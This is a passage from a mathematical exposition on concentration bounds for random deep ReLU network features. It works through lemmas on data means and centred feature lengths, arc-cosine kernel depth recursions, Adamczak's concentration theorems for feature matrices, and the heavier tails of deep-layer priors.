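Z_k(x) = ‖f_k(x) − μ_k‖.

Claim (b) is that, for nearly every draw of the weights, Z_k(x) is of the same order as the feature length for all N data points at once. Nguyen and colleagues prove this in their Lemmas C.2 to C.4. In August 2022 they corrected two other lemmas in the paper, leaving these three unchanged.

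We compare everything with the expected squared length of the features for an input of squared length d,

M_k = d · (n_1β_1²/2) ⋯ (n_kβ_k²/2).

Nguyen and colleagues leave out the factors of 1/2, which only changes the constants when the depth is fixed. Under He initialisation, M_k = n_k. For fixed weights, the average squared length splits into two parts:

E_x‖f_k(x)‖² = ‖μ_k‖² + E_x[Z_k(x)²].

Lemma C.1 shows that the left side is of order M_k. Lemma C.2 shows the same for the first term on the right, and Lemma C.4 for the second. Lemma C.3 then extends the result from the average of Z_k² to the value of Z_k at each data point. Its proof doesn't use Lemma C.2, so a reader who only needs claim (b) can skip the next part. The kernel argument later divides by the length of μ_k.

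### Lemma C.2: the data mean is long

The upper bound follows from Jensen's inequality, since ‖μ_k‖² is at most E_x‖f_k(x)‖².

For the lower bound, fix W_1, …, W_{k−1} and average over W_k. Neuron j contributes (E_x f_{k,j}(x))² to ‖μ_k‖². The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, and the positive part of a standard Gaussian has mean 1/√(2π), so

E_{W_k}‖μ_k‖² ≥ Σ_j (E_x E_{w_j} f_{k,j}(x))² = (n_kβ_k²/(2π)) (E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖)².

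The average length E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖ is at least ‖μ_{k−1}‖, which allows an induction over the layers. By Bernstein's inequality, as in Lemma C.1, ‖μ_k‖² is at least half its conditional mean, except with probability exp(−Ω(n_k)). The failure probabilities are over the weights alone and add up to Σ_{l≤k} exp(−Ω(n_l)).

The printed proof gives the induction step but not the starting layer. The induction has to start at layer 1, because at layer 0 the claim would be that ‖Ex‖² is of order d, which is false for centred data. At layer 1 the displayed inequality contains (E‖x‖)² instead, which is of order d by the first scaling condition on the data.

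Each step of the induction loses a factor of π relative to M_k. After three layers the bound guarantees only about 3% of M_3, even before the losses from Bernstein's inequality, while the true figure in a wide network is about 60%. We can keep the loss from compounding by using E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖ directly instead of replacing it with ‖μ_{k−1}‖. If f_{k−1} has a moderate Lipschitz constant, the length ‖f_{k−1}(x)‖ concentrates over inputs, so the square of its mean is close to its mean square. The displayed inequality then gives about M_k/π at every layer.

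### Lemma C.4: the centred features are long on average

Let y be an independent copy of x. Then ‖μ_k‖² = E_x E_y[f_k(x)·f_k(y)], so we need to know how one layer changes the inner product of two feature vectors. Let a and b be the features of x and y at layer k − 1, and let t be the cosine of the angle between them. For a Gaussian weight vector w with variance β_k² in each coordinate,

E_w[σ(w·a)σ(w·b)] = (β_k²/2) ‖a‖‖b‖ κ(t), where κ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)t)/π.

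Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove this formula in polar coordinates. They also compute the derivative κ′(t) = 1 − arccos(t)/π, which rises from 0 at t = −1 to 1 at t = 1. So κ is convex, with κ(−1) = 0 and κ(1) = 1. Its graph lies below the chord between these two points and above its tangent at t = 1:

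t ≤ κ(t) ≤ (1 + t)/2.

Nguyen and colleagues instead expand ReLU in Hermite polynomials and reach the same upper bound on the inner product. They keep the linear term, whose squared coefficient is 1/4, and replace all the other powers of t with 1. The squares of the remaining coefficients also add up to 1/4.

Now fix W_1, …, W_{k−1} and average over W_k. The upper bound on κ gives

E_{W_k}‖μ_k‖² ≤ (n_kβ_k²/4) · ((E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖)² + ‖μ_{k−1}‖²).

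The average of E_x‖f_k(x)‖² over W_k is (n_kβ_k²/2) E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖². Subtracting and using (E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖)² ≤ E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖² gives the lower bound below. The upper bound follows in the same way from κ(t) ≥ t.

(n_kβ_k²/4) E_x[Z_{k−1}²] ≤ E_{W_k}E_x[Z_k²] ≤ (n_kβ_k²/2) E_x[Z_{k−1}²].

The centred share is the ratio E_x[Z_k²]/M_k. Since M_k is n_kβ_k²/2 times M_{k−1}, each layer multiplies the centred share by a factor between 1/2 and 1, on average over that layer's weights.

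The induction starts at k = 0 with the third scaling condition, that E‖x − Ex‖² is at least of order d. The proof needs this condition. *Analyzing the Neural Tangent Kernel of Periodically Activated Coordinate Networks* (Saratchandran, Chng and Lucey, 2024) extends the argument to cosine activations but assumes only the first two scaling conditions and Lipschitz concentration. A distribution that always returns the same vector of length √d satisfies these assumptions, but it gives every data point the same features, so the feature matrix has rank at most 1. The paper's lower bound on the smallest singular value of this matrix is therefore false as stated for two or more data points. The third condition rules out this counterexample.

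The last step is to replace the average of E_x[Z_k²] over W_k with its actual value. Given the earlier layers, E_x[Z_k²] is a sum of independent terms, one per neuron, where the term for neuron j is the variance of f_{k,j}(x) over inputs. By Bernstein's inequality, this sum is between 1/2 and 3/2 times its average over W_k, except with probability exp(−Ω(n_k)).

The constant in this Ω depends on depth. Nguyen and colleagues bound the scale of each neuron's term by a constant times β_k² E_x‖f_{k−1}(x)‖², which involves the whole squared length. If the centred share of that squared length is s, the terms have a mean of about s times this bound, and Bernstein's inequality then gives an exponent of order n_k s². With the guaranteed s = 2^(−k), the exponent is of order n_k/4^k, which is about 0.001 for ten layers of width 1000.

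A small change to the proof removes this loss. The variance of f_{k,j}(x) is half the mean squared difference between its values at x and y. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the absolute difference is at most |w_j·(f_{k−1}(x) − f_{k−1}(y))|. The scale of the neuron's term is therefore at most a constant times β_k² E_x[Z_{k−1}²], which is the same order as the term's mean. The exponent is then of order n_k, with a constant that doesn't depend on the depth.

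### Lemma C.3: from the average to every data point

So far we know the average of Z_k² for nearly every draw of the weights. To reach individual inputs, fix weights for which Lemma C.4 holds and for which f_k has Lipschitz constant at most K. The distance to a fixed point has Lipschitz constant 1, so Z_k has Lipschitz constant at most K as a function of x. From here on, all randomness is in the input, and the data assumption gives

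P(|Z_k − EZ_k| > t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²/K²).

This bound is centred at the mean of Z_k, while Lemma C.4 concerns the mean of Z_k². The difference between E[Z_k²] and (EZ_k)² is the variance of Z_k, and integrating the tail bound controls it:

Var(Z_k) = ∫₀^∞ P(|Z_k − EZ_k| > √s) ds ≤ ∫₀^∞ 2exp(−cs/K²) ds = 2K²/c.

So (EZ_k)² ≥ E[Z_k²] − 2K²/c. If K² is much smaller than M_k, the mean of Z_k is of order √M_k. The argument must use Z_k rather than Z_k², which need not be a Lipschitz function of an unbounded input.

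Now set t = EZ_k/2. The probability that Z_k(x) falls outside the range from EZ_k/2 to 3EZ_k/2 is at most 2exp(−c(EZ_k)²/(4K²)). Inserting the lower bound on (EZ_k)² costs a factor of √e, and a union bound over the data points costs a factor of N. With the weights fixed, the probability that some x_i falls outside this range is therefore at most

3.3 · N · exp(−cE[Z_k²]/(4K²)).

This form makes the role of each quantity explicit. Nguyen and colleagues don't state it, because they go straight to orders of magnitude. They take K from their own theorem. Its proof counts activation patterns, the records of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input, and bounds K² by a constant times

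(n_0 n_1 ⋯ n_k / min_{0≤l≤k} n_l) · log n_1 ⋯ log n_{k−1} · β_1² ⋯ β_k².

Dividing E[Z_k²] by this leaves the smallest width over the product of the logarithms. Their conclusion is that Z_k(x_i)² is of order M_k for all N points, with probability at least

1 − N exp(−Ω(min_{0≤l≤k} n_l / (log n_1 ⋯ log n_{k−1}))) − Σ_{l≤k} exp(−Ω(n_l)),

jointly over the weights and the data points. The minimum includes n_0 = d. The lemma requires the product of the logarithms to be much smaller than the smallest width, so that K² is much smaller than M_k.

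The factor N multiplies only the first exponential term, because the others concern only the weights. The union bound works even if the data points depend on each other, as long as each is independent of the weights.

The lemma measures distances from μ_k, the mean over the data distribution, rather than from the mean over the N sample points. If we subtracted the sample mean, the distance at x_i would also depend on every other data point. For independent data, the two means are close, since their mean squared distance is E[Z_k²]/N. A proof can therefore centre at μ_k first and then bound the error from replacing μ_k with the sample mean.

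The Lipschitz constant is the only ingredient of Lemma C.3 that requires control over all pairs of inputs at once. Saratchandran and colleagues assume a bound for cosine networks and support it with measurements, without proving it. Bombari and colleagues work with smooth activations and allow the width to grow by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next. All the operator norms are then of order 1, so at fixed depth their product is a good enough bound and no logarithms appear.

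### One layer of 1000 neurons

For a single layer and standard Gaussian inputs, the two parts of the squared length have exact formulas. If w_j is the weight vector of neuron j, then w_j·x is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w_j‖. The neuron's activation has mean ‖w_j‖/√(2π) and mean square ‖w_j‖²/2 over inputs. Summing over the neurons gives

E_x‖f_1(x)‖² = ½ Σ_j‖w_j‖² and ‖μ_1‖² = (1/(2π)) Σ_j‖w_j‖².

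The data mean therefore has exactly 1/π of the average squared length, about 32%, whatever the weights are.

With d = n_1 = 1000 and He initialisation, the sum Σ_j‖w_j‖² has a million independent terms, a mean of 2000 and a standard deviation of 2.8. The average squared length of the features is therefore about 1000, of which 318 comes from their mean over the data and 682 from the centred features. Across draws of the weights, each of these three figures has a standard deviation below 0.2% of its value.

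The Lipschitz constant of f_1 is at most the operator norm of W_1, which is close to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for a matrix of this size. Take K = 2√2. For Gaussian inputs c = 1/2, so Z_1 has variance at most 4K² = 32 by the argument above. The mean of Z_1 then lies between √(682 − 32) ≈ 25.5 and √682 ≈ 26.1. The probability that Z_1 misses its mean by half or more is at most

3.3 · exp(−682/64) ≈ 0.00008.

The operator norm can slightly exceed 2√2, but it exceeds 3 in fewer than one in a thousand draws of the weights. Using K = 3 gives a bound of 0.0003 instead. Both bounds are far too pessimistic. By direct calculation, the standard deviation of Z_1 is about 1, so a deviation of half the mean is about 13 standard deviations.

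The pessimism matters because the union bound multiplies the failure probability by the number of data points. With K = 2√2, the failure probability for 1000 points is at most 0.08, but for 60,000 points the bound is 4.7, which is vacuous. Doubling both d and n_1 doubles the exponent and reduces the bound for 60,000 points to 0.0001. For one layer, the number of points the bound can cover grows exponentially with the width, as long as d grows with it.

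### How the centred share shrinks with depth

In a deeper network, E[Z_k²] is the centred share times M_k, so we need to know how fast the share falls. In a wide layer, an inner product of features is close to its mean over that layer's weights. If two inputs have features with cosine t at one layer, they have cosine close to κ(t) at the next. Two independent Gaussian inputs are nearly perpendicular when d is large, so the cosine follows the recursion

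c_0 = 0, c_k = κ(c_{k−1}).

Nearly all pairs of inputs have about the same cosine c_k, and nearly all features have about the same length. The squared length of μ_k is the average inner product of two independent feature vectors, so it is about c_k M_k. This leaves a centred share of 1 − c_k, which is 0.68, 0.51 and 0.40 at the first three layers.

The scale of the weights cancels in this calculation, so the shares are the same for any β_k as long as the network has no biases.

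To see what happens at large depth, write c_k = cos θ_k. For small angles, Jakub and Nica note that the recursion becomes θ_{k+1}² ≈ θ_k²(1 − 2θ_k/(3π)), so 1/θ_k grows by about 1/(3π) per layer. The angle is then about 3π/k and the centred share about θ_k²/2. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, prove this limit for infinitely wide ReLU networks:

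1 − c_k ~ 9π²/(2k²).

The limiting formula becomes accurate slowly as depth increases. At layer 10 it gives 0.44, while the recursion gives 0.13. At layer 100 the values are closer, 0.0044 and about 0.0036. For networks of ordinary depth, iterating κ is better than using the formula.

The lower bound in Lemma C.4 halves the share at every layer, so it guarantees only 0.001 at layer 10, less than a hundredth of the true value. The factor 1/2 is exact only for inputs that point in opposite directions. ReLU features cannot do this after the first layer, because they have no negative coordinates and all their cosines lie between 0 and 1. On that range, κ lies on or below its chord, so κ(t) ≤ 1/π + (1 − 1/π)t. Repeating the proof with this bound improves the factor from 0.5 to 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68 at every layer after the first. This raises the lower bound at layer 10 to 0.016, but the bound still falls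 exponentially with depth. To recover the 1/k² rate, a proof has to track how the cosines change from layer to layer.

Hayou and colleagues also show how the rate depends on other design choices. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, keep the rate at 1/k² for ReLU. Smooth activations such as tanh give a slower rate of 1/k when the weight and bias variances are on the boundary between order and chaos, so deep layers keep more of the centred part. For ReLU networks with biases and a weight variance below the He value, the cosines approach 1 exponentially fast.

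The recursion leaves out the extra shrinking of the angle at finite width, which Jakub and Nica estimate as a factor of about exp(−1/n) per layer. Until the depth reaches the width, this effect is weaker than the shrinking that the recursion includes. Over k layers, it multiplies the centred share by about exp(−2k/n), which is 0.82 for 100 layers of width 1000.

The recursion does not capture how the angle between a given pair of inputs also varies from one network to the next. Jakub and Nica find that each layer adds about 8/n to the variance of log sin²θ. They simulated 5,000 networks of width 256 with two inputs at an initial angle of 0.1. A statistical test could not distinguish the simulated distribution from their prediction at layer 1 or layer 30.

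Dirksen and colleagues prove a finite-width version of the recursion. In a He-initialised network of width n and depth L, the inner product of the features of two fixed inputs at layer k differs from its predicted value by at most 8kε times the product of the expected lengths. For any ε below about 0.35/L, this holds for all hidden layers at once with probability at least 1 − 8L exp(−cε²n) over the weights. The centred share is of order 1/k², so resolving it with this bound requires ε of order 1/k³ and a width at least of order k⁶. The width actually needed is probably much smaller, since Jakub and Nica's corrections are small once n is much larger than k.

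### Putting in a Lipschitz constant

We now substitute a Lipschitz constant into the bound 3.3N exp(−cE[Z_k²]/(4K²)) to find the depth at which it becomes vacuous. The results below combine Lemma C.3, the arc-cosine recursion and published bounds on K, and do not appear in the source papers. We assume a network with equal widths n, He initialisation and standard Gaussian inputs.

The product of the operator norms gives K² ≈ 8^k when d = n. With c = 1/2, the failure probability for one input is then at most

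3.3 · exp(−(1 − c_k) n / 8^(k+1)).

For n = 1000, the exponent is −10.7 at the first layer but −0.99 at the second, where the bound is 1.2. The product bound is therefore vacuous beyond the first layer at this width. In general, it is useful only when n is much larger than k²8^k, which limits the depth k to about log n/log 8.

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues doesn't help here. For equal widths, its bound on K² grows by a factor of 2 log n per layer, which is 13.8 at n = 1000, compared with 8 for the product. Even if all its hidden constants were 1, the ratio of the smallest width to the product of logarithms would fall from 1000 at the first layer to 3.0 at the fourth and 0.44 at the fifth.

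The theorem is useful when the layer widths are uneven. Suppose the input and the second layer have m coordinates, while the first and third layers have m². The product bound on K² then grows at the same rate in m as the squared feature length, so it gives no concentration at layer 3, however large m is. The bound from activation patterns gives an exponent of order m/(log m)², which grows with m.

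The October 2026 version of the paper by Dirksen and colleagues has a bound on K that doesn't grow with depth. The proof chooses finitely many points so densely that every point of the unit sphere is close to one of them, and shows that few neurons switch on or off between neighbouring inputs. The paper gives every weight before the last layer variance 2/n, so the features have the same expected squared length as the input. In this scaling, every feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most an absolute constant C, with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd log(n/d)) over the weights, provided that n ≥ Cd and

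n ≥ C L² d log(n/d) (L + log(n/d)).

He initialisation gives the first layer variance 2/d instead, which multiplies both Z_k and K by √(n/d) and leaves their ratio unchanged. We can apply the result with L = k by dropping the layers above k. In their scaling, E[Z_k²] is about (1 − c_k)d, so the failure probability over the data points is at most

3.3 · N · exp(−c′(1 − c_k)d),

where c′ is an absolute constant. Since 1 − c_k is of order 1/k², the exponent is of order d/k². The bound therefore stays useful as long as k² log N is much smaller than d.

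For this to hold at finite width, the width must also be at least of order k⁶ log k (for k ≥ 2), so that the centred share follows the recursion for nearly every draw of the weights. Under these conditions, all N points have Z_k(x_i) within half of its mean, with probability at least

1 − 3.3N exp(−c″d/k²) − exp(−cd log(n/d)) − Ck exp(−cn/k⁶)

jointly over the weights and the data points, with absolute constants c, c″ and C that can differ from those above.

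The table shows how much the choice of Lipschitz bound matters. The last two columns give the size needed to keep the failure probability for one Gaussian input at or below 1%, assuming the weights satisfy the Lipschitz bound. Dirksen and colleagues don't compute their constant, so the last column uses K = 2 as an illustration.

| Layer k | Centred share 1 − c_k | Share guaranteed by Lemma C.4, on average | d and n needed with the product bound | d needed with K = 2 |
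|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 540 | 270 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 5,900 | 370 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 60,000 | 470 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 5.8 million | 700 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 390 billion | 1,400 |

The last column concerns only the input dimension, and the condition on the width is much more demanding. Even if its constant C were 1, a ten-layer network would need a width about 20,000 times the input dimension. So the depth-independent bound greatly improves the theorem, but the theorem still doesn't cover networks of ordinary size.

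For Gaussian inputs, the restriction to depths well below √d is real and would remain even with a perfect Lipschitz bound. Let r = ‖x‖ and let m be its mean. In a very wide network, with features scaled to the length of the input, the recursion gives

Z_k(x)² ≈ c_k(r − m)² + (1 − c_k)r².

The second term is about (1 − c_k)d, which concentrates but shrinks like d/k². The first term comes from variation in the input's length, which ReLU layers without biases preserve. Its mean is about 1/2 at large depth for any d, and it doesn't concentrate. The two terms are equal on average when k is about 9√d, or about 300 layers for d = 1000. In a much deeper network, Z_k is close to |r − m| and falls below half its mean for about 31% of inputs.

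## Treating weights and inputs as random together

Fixing the weights and treating the inputs one at a time works well for lengths and distances, because a union bound over the N data points increases the bound on the failure probability by only a factor of N. It works less well for quantities that depend on every data point and every weight, such as the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel. For these, Adamczak proves concentration for any Lipschitz function of the whole feature matrix, treating the weights and data as jointly random. Probabilities below are over both unless stated otherwise.

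Let H_k be the n_k × N matrix whose columns are the feature vectors f_k(x_i) divided by √n_k. Adamczak gives the weights variance 1/n_{k−1}, half the He value, which only changes the constants. If G_k denotes the weights rescaled to variance 1, then

H_0 = X/√d and H_k = σ(G_kᵀH_{k−1} + b_k1ᵀ)/√n_k,

where X is the d × N data matrix, and b_k1ᵀ adds the same bias vector b_k to every column. The columns of H_k have length of order 1, so H_k has length of order √N when we read it as one long vector. Lipschitz constants of functions of H_k refer to this length.

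### What the theorems assume

The main assumption is that the random vector formed by joining the data, weights and biases has Lipschitz concentration. These components can depend on each other. Gaussian and uniform weights qualify, and so do random orthogonal weight matrices, which some practitioners use for initialisation. The data and weights must have mean zero, and so must the biases if the activation is unbounded.

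N must also be at most a constant multiple of every layer width, and no layer can be narrower than the previous one by more than a constant factor. The second condition is unnecessary if the layers are independent of each other and of the data.

Assuming Lipschitz concentration for the data matrix is stronger than assuming it for each input, even when the inputs are independent. Suppose one coordinate of each input is a fair coin flip and the others are standard Gaussians. A single input then has Lipschitz concentration with a constant that doesn't depend on d. But the matrix X contains N independent coin flips, and a 1-Lipschitz function on the binary cube can fluctuate by order N^(1/4). In general, joining m independent vectors can increase the fluctuations by a factor of √m, which is small for a few layers of weights but large for thousands of data points. This increase doesn't occur if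 each input satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, because the same constant then holds for any number of independent inputs taken together.

### Where the tail stops being Gaussian

For bounded Lipschitz activations such as tanh, Adamczak's Theorem 3.1 gives a sub-Gaussian tail for every 1-Lipschitz function φ of the feature matrix:

P(|φ(H_k) − Eφ(H_k)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²).

The constant c depends on the depth, the activation and the size ratios, but not on N. So φ(H_k) fluctuates by at most order 1, while H_k has length of order √N.

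Theorem 3.7 covers all Lipschitz activations, including ReLU. The bound becomes

2exp(−c min_{1≤j≤k+1} N^((j−1)/j) t^(2/j)).

This is easier to read with s = t/√N, the deviation relative to the typical length of H_k. The j-th term is then N s^(2/j). For s ≤ 1 the smallest term is the first, and for s ≥ 1 it is the last, so the intermediate terms never matter. The bound is simply

2exp(−cN min(s², s^(2/(k+1)))).

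The tail is therefore sub-Gaussian until the deviation is as large as the feature matrix. If the activation at layer k is bounded by κ, H_k has length at most κ√N, so deviations cannot exceed 2κ√N. This removes the heavy part of the tail, even if earlier activations are unbounded.

These theorems describe how fluctuations scale, but their constants are too loose for numerical use. With three layers of equal width and standard Gaussian variables, the proof of Theorem 3.1 allows each layer after the first to amplify a perturbation by a factor of 362, although the operator norm of the scaled weight matrix is about 2. Adamczak doesn't try to optimise the constants but points out a better choice for readers who need explicit ones.

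### The induction and its exponent

When the layers are independent, the proof splits the deviation at layer k into two parts:

φ(H_k) − Eφ(H_k) = [φ(H_k) − E_{W_k}φ(H_k)] + [E_{W_k}φ(H_k) − Eφ(H_k)].

The second bracket no longer depends on W_k. It is the deviation from its mean of g(H_{k−1}), where g(h) averages φ over the weights and biases of layer k. For two matrices h and h′ and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1,

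|g(h) − g(h′)| ≤ E‖G_kᵀ(h − h′)‖/√n_k ≤ ‖h − h′‖.

The last step holds because each of the n_k rows of G_kᵀ(h − h′) has expected squared length ‖h − h′‖². So g is again 1-Lipschitz, and the induction hypothesis for H_{k−1} applies. Averaging over the weights first avoids their operator norm, so the condition on consecutive widths is not needed when the layers are independent.

For the first bracket, we fix H_{k−1}. As a function of G_k and b_k, φ(H_k) then has Lipschitz constant at most (‖H_{k−1}‖_op + √N)/√n_k, where ‖·‖_op is the operator norm. Its fluctuations are sub-Gaussian, but their scale is random because it depends on H_{k−1}. The operator norm is a 1-Lipschitz function of H_{k−1}, so the induction hypothesis also bounds its tail.

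The exponent comes from multiplying Gaussian factors, one from the data and one from each layer. By the earlier argument for products of Gaussians, the tail falls like exp(−t^(2/(k+1))), up to constants and powers of N.

A linear network shows that this exponent of t cannot be improved for general Lipschitz activations. In a linear network, each entry of H_k is a polynomial of degree k + 1 in the Gaussian weights and data, with one factor from each layer and one from X, so multiplying all the Gaussians by r multiplies the entry by r^(k+1). The entry therefore reaches a value t when the Gaussians lie near a fixed point scaled up by r = t^(1/(k+1)), which has probability about exp(−Cr²) = exp(−Ct^(2/(k+1))) for fixed widths.

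For dependent layers, Adamczak starts from a set of good draws, on which φ(H_k) is at most its median and the relevant operator norms have their usual size. This set has probability at least 1/4, so by concentration nearly every draw is within a moderate distance r of it. Moving a distance r from a good draw changes H_k by at most a constant times

r + r²/√N + … + r^(k+1)/N^(k/2).

Setting the j-th term equal to t gives r² = N^((j−1)/j) t^(2/j), which is the j-th term in Theorem 3.7. The proof requires bounded operator norms only for the good draw, so the network doesn't have to be Lipschitz on the rest of the space.

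### What more data cannot average out

Let a be the average activation over all neurons of layer k and all data points. The theorems guarantee only that a has fluctuations of order at most 1/√N, because √N·a is a 1-Lipschitz function of H_k. An average of N·n_k independent numbers would typically have fluctuations of order 1/√(N·n_k), but the activations share weights. Adamczak's counterexamples show why the bound can't be much better in general, and why the conditions on the sizes are needed.

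In the simplest example, the data and weights are zero, the n_1 biases are drawn uniformly from (−1, 1), and the activation leaves numbers in this range unchanged. All N columns of H_1 are then identical because they share the same biases, and √N·a has variance N/(3n_1). The average a has standard deviation 1/√(3n_1), or 0.018 for 1000 neurons, regardless of the number of data points. If the biases are random, a bound over weights and data together must therefore contain the ratio N/n_1. Starting the biases at zero removes this source of fluctuation, but only in the first layer.

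From the second layer on, the same effect can occur without biases. ReLU features have a nonzero data mean μ_1, so a second-layer neuron with weights w is shifted by w·μ_1 for every input. Adamczak's example, which uses ReLU capped at 1, shows that a 1-Lipschitz function of the second-layer features can have variance of order N/n_2. For ordinary ReLU under He initialisation, in a wide network with high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the arc-cosine formula gives a covariance of 0.494 − 0.318, or about 0.18, between the activations of one second-layer neuron at two independent inputs. The neuron's average over the data set therefore has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.42 across draws of the weights, however large the data set is.

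For 60,000 data points and layers of width 1000, the corresponding 1-Lipschitz function has a standard deviation of 3.2, so it would be wrong to claim that it fluctuates by order 1 with a constant independent of N/n_2. When the data set is much larger than the widths, a proof should either include a factor of √(N/n) or hold the weights fixed and use only the randomness of the data.

A narrow layer causes fluctuations that wider layers after it don't remove. Suppose the second layer has a single neuron and the third is very wide. Without biases, each third-layer ReLU feature vector is the same random vector multiplied by that neuron's activation. In the ReLU network above, the average activation of the third layer then varies from network to network by 74% of its mean, and making the third layer wider or adding data doesn't reduce this. In Adamczak's version, which has different activations,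 the variance of a 1-Lipschitz function of the third layer likewise grows in proportion to N. The bound for an autoencoder, which passes its input through a narrow middle layer, should therefore use the narrowest width, because the average width and the width of the last layer are poor guides to the fluctuations.

When the data are low-dimensional, widening the network improves concentration only up to a point. Suppose d = 1, inputs and weights are uniform on (−1, 1), and the activation is the absolute value, capped at 1. The average activation a of the first layer is then the average of |w| over neurons times the average of |x| over the N data points. As the width grows, the first factor converges to 1/2, but variation in the second still gives √N·a a standard deviation of about 0.14. This case matters for networks whose inputs are a few coordinates in space and time. The constant c in Theorems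 3.1 and 3.7 tends to infinity only if d grows and N/n_k tends to zero in every layer.

Dependence between layers requires an extra condition, as tied weights show. Suppose a two-layer linear network's second weight matrix is the transpose of its first, and its hidden layer is much wider than its input. The product of the two matrices is then close to a multiple of the identity, and H_2 is about √(n_1/d) times H_0. With independent weights, the length of H_2 would stay of order √N. A proof for tied weights must therefore limit how much wider the hidden layer is than the output, which is unnecessary for independent weights.

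### Odd activations remove the common shift

Theorem 3.14 gives a better rate by ruling out anything that shifts all the data points together. It assumes independent layers, no biases, weights with a symmetric distribution, centred data and an odd activation, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t). The identity, tanh and sine qualify, but ReLU does not. If N is at most a constant multiple of every width, then

P(|φ(H_k) − Eφ(H_k)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−c min(N, d) min(t², t^(2/(k+1)))).

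Flipping the signs of the weights in layer k flips the sign of H_k, so H_k has mean zero over those weights. The operator norm of H_k is then typically of order 1 + √(N/d), and the first bracket in the induction shrinks by a factor of √min(N, d). For N and d both of order 1000, the fluctuations are of order 0.03 instead of order 1.

For ReLU under He initialisation, the common mean gives H_1 an operator norm of about √(N/π), or 18 for N = 1000, because all N columns contribute to the same direction. This norm does not affect the first layer, where only the norm of the data enters the bound, but it amplifies the randomness of the second layer's weights.

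The minimum with N is also necessary. For a single data point and a single linear neuron, the output Σ_i w_i x_i/√d has variance 1 however large d is. If d is at most a constant multiple of every width, this case is excluded and d can replace min(N, d).

### The spectrum of the conjugate kernel

The matrix H_kᵀH_k is the conjugate kernel divided by n_k, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of H_k. By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the ordered list of singular values is a 1-Lipschitz function of the matrix, so Adamczak's theorems apply to it. Summing a 1-Lipschitz function over all N singular values gives a Lipschitz constant of √N, and averaging gives 1/√N.

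For ReLU, this average therefore fluctuates by at most order 1/√N, so the distribution of the eigenvalues is close to its mean for large N, though the mean may depend on N. An individual singular value can still fluctuate by order 1, which is as large as the small singular values, so the theorem doesn't bound the smallest one away from zero.

Under the conditions of Theorem 3.14, with N at most proportional to d, even the sum over all N eigenvalues fluctuates only by order 1. Its tail is heavier than before for large deviations, with exponent t^(1/(k+1)), because squaring the singular values doubles the degree of the polynomial. Adamczak also bounds the expected 1-Wasserstein distance between the eigenvalue distribution and its mean by C/N^(2/3). The proof approximates every 1-Lipschitz test function by one with M straight pieces. The approximation adds an error of order 1/M and the random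 fluctuations add one of order √M/N. The two errors have the same order when M = N^(2/3).

The table collects the three results for layer k. All of them require N to be at most a constant multiple of every width.

| Activation | Further conditions | Tail for 1-Lipschitz φ | Average of a 1-Lipschitz function over the singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded and Lipschitz | Independent layers, or widths that shrink by at most a constant factor | 2exp(−ct²) | Fluctuates by order 1/√N |
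| Lipschitz, including ReLU | Independent layers, or widths that shrink by at most a constant factor | 2exp(−cN min(s², s^(2/(k+1)))), s = t/√N | Fluctuates by order 1/√N |
| Odd and Lipschitz | Independent layers, symmetric weights, no biases | 2exp(−c min(N, d) min(t², t^(2/(k+1)))) | Fluctuates by order 1/N if N is at most proportional to d |

*A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, by Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018), treated the one-layer case earlier, with a fixed data matrix and only the weights random. Every 1-Lipschitz function of H_1 fluctuates by order 1/√N if N, d and n_1 grow in proportion and the data matrix has bounded operator norm when scaled so that a typical column has length of order 1. This also holds for ReLU, because there is no later layer for the common mean to affect.

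The paper also finds where the eigenvalues are, which concentration alone cannot do. Let Φ be the N × N matrix of expected products of one neuron's activations at pairs of data points. The eigenvalue distribution of the conjugate kernel approaches that of a sample covariance matrix built from n_1 independent vectors with covariance Φ. The proof uses the average of 1/(λ_i + γ) over the eigenvalues λ_i, for a fixed γ > 0. This average is a Lipschitz function of the features, so it stays close to its mean, which the authors compute separately. The proof gives a constant that shrinks like γ³ for small γ, although the printed bound has γ².

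Louart and his co-authors expected a nonzero mean activation to produce one large singular value and leave the others of order 1. They say their method can't show this, because it bounds the operator norm by the Frobenius norm.

### Heavier tails in deeper layers

Earlier work on Bayesian neural networks, where the random initial weights serve as a prior distribution, found the same kind of exponent for a single neuron and a fixed input. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) proves that a neuron at layer k has a tail bound with exponent x^(2/k), up to constants. The first layer is Gaussian, the second has exponential tails, and deeper layers have heavier ones. The power of x is 2/k instead of Adamczak's 2/(k + 1) because the input is not random.

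Their proof tracks how moments grow with their order m. For a Gaussian U, (E|U|^m)^(1/m) grows like √m. Multiplying a feature by an independent Gaussian weight contributes another factor of √m, so after k layers the growth is m^(k/2), provided the activation grows linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. The proof also shows that powers of the features have non-negative covariance, so cancellation can't make the tail lighter when many such products are added.

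The paper also states that batch and layer normalisation leave the tails unchanged. This is wrong for layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's n activations and divides by their standard deviation. Each normalised activation is at most √n in absolute value, so it has no heavy tail. Batch normalisation during training bounds the activations in the same way, with the batch size in place of n.

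Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, add a matching lower bound for ReLU networks. At any finite width, the tail at layer k is exp(−x^(2/k)), up to factors in the exponent that vary more slowly than any power of x. Their theorem also allows heavier-tailed weights. If the weights have tails like exp(−|w|^p), the power of x in the exponent at layer k is p/k, so Laplace weights, with p = 1, give x^(1/k).

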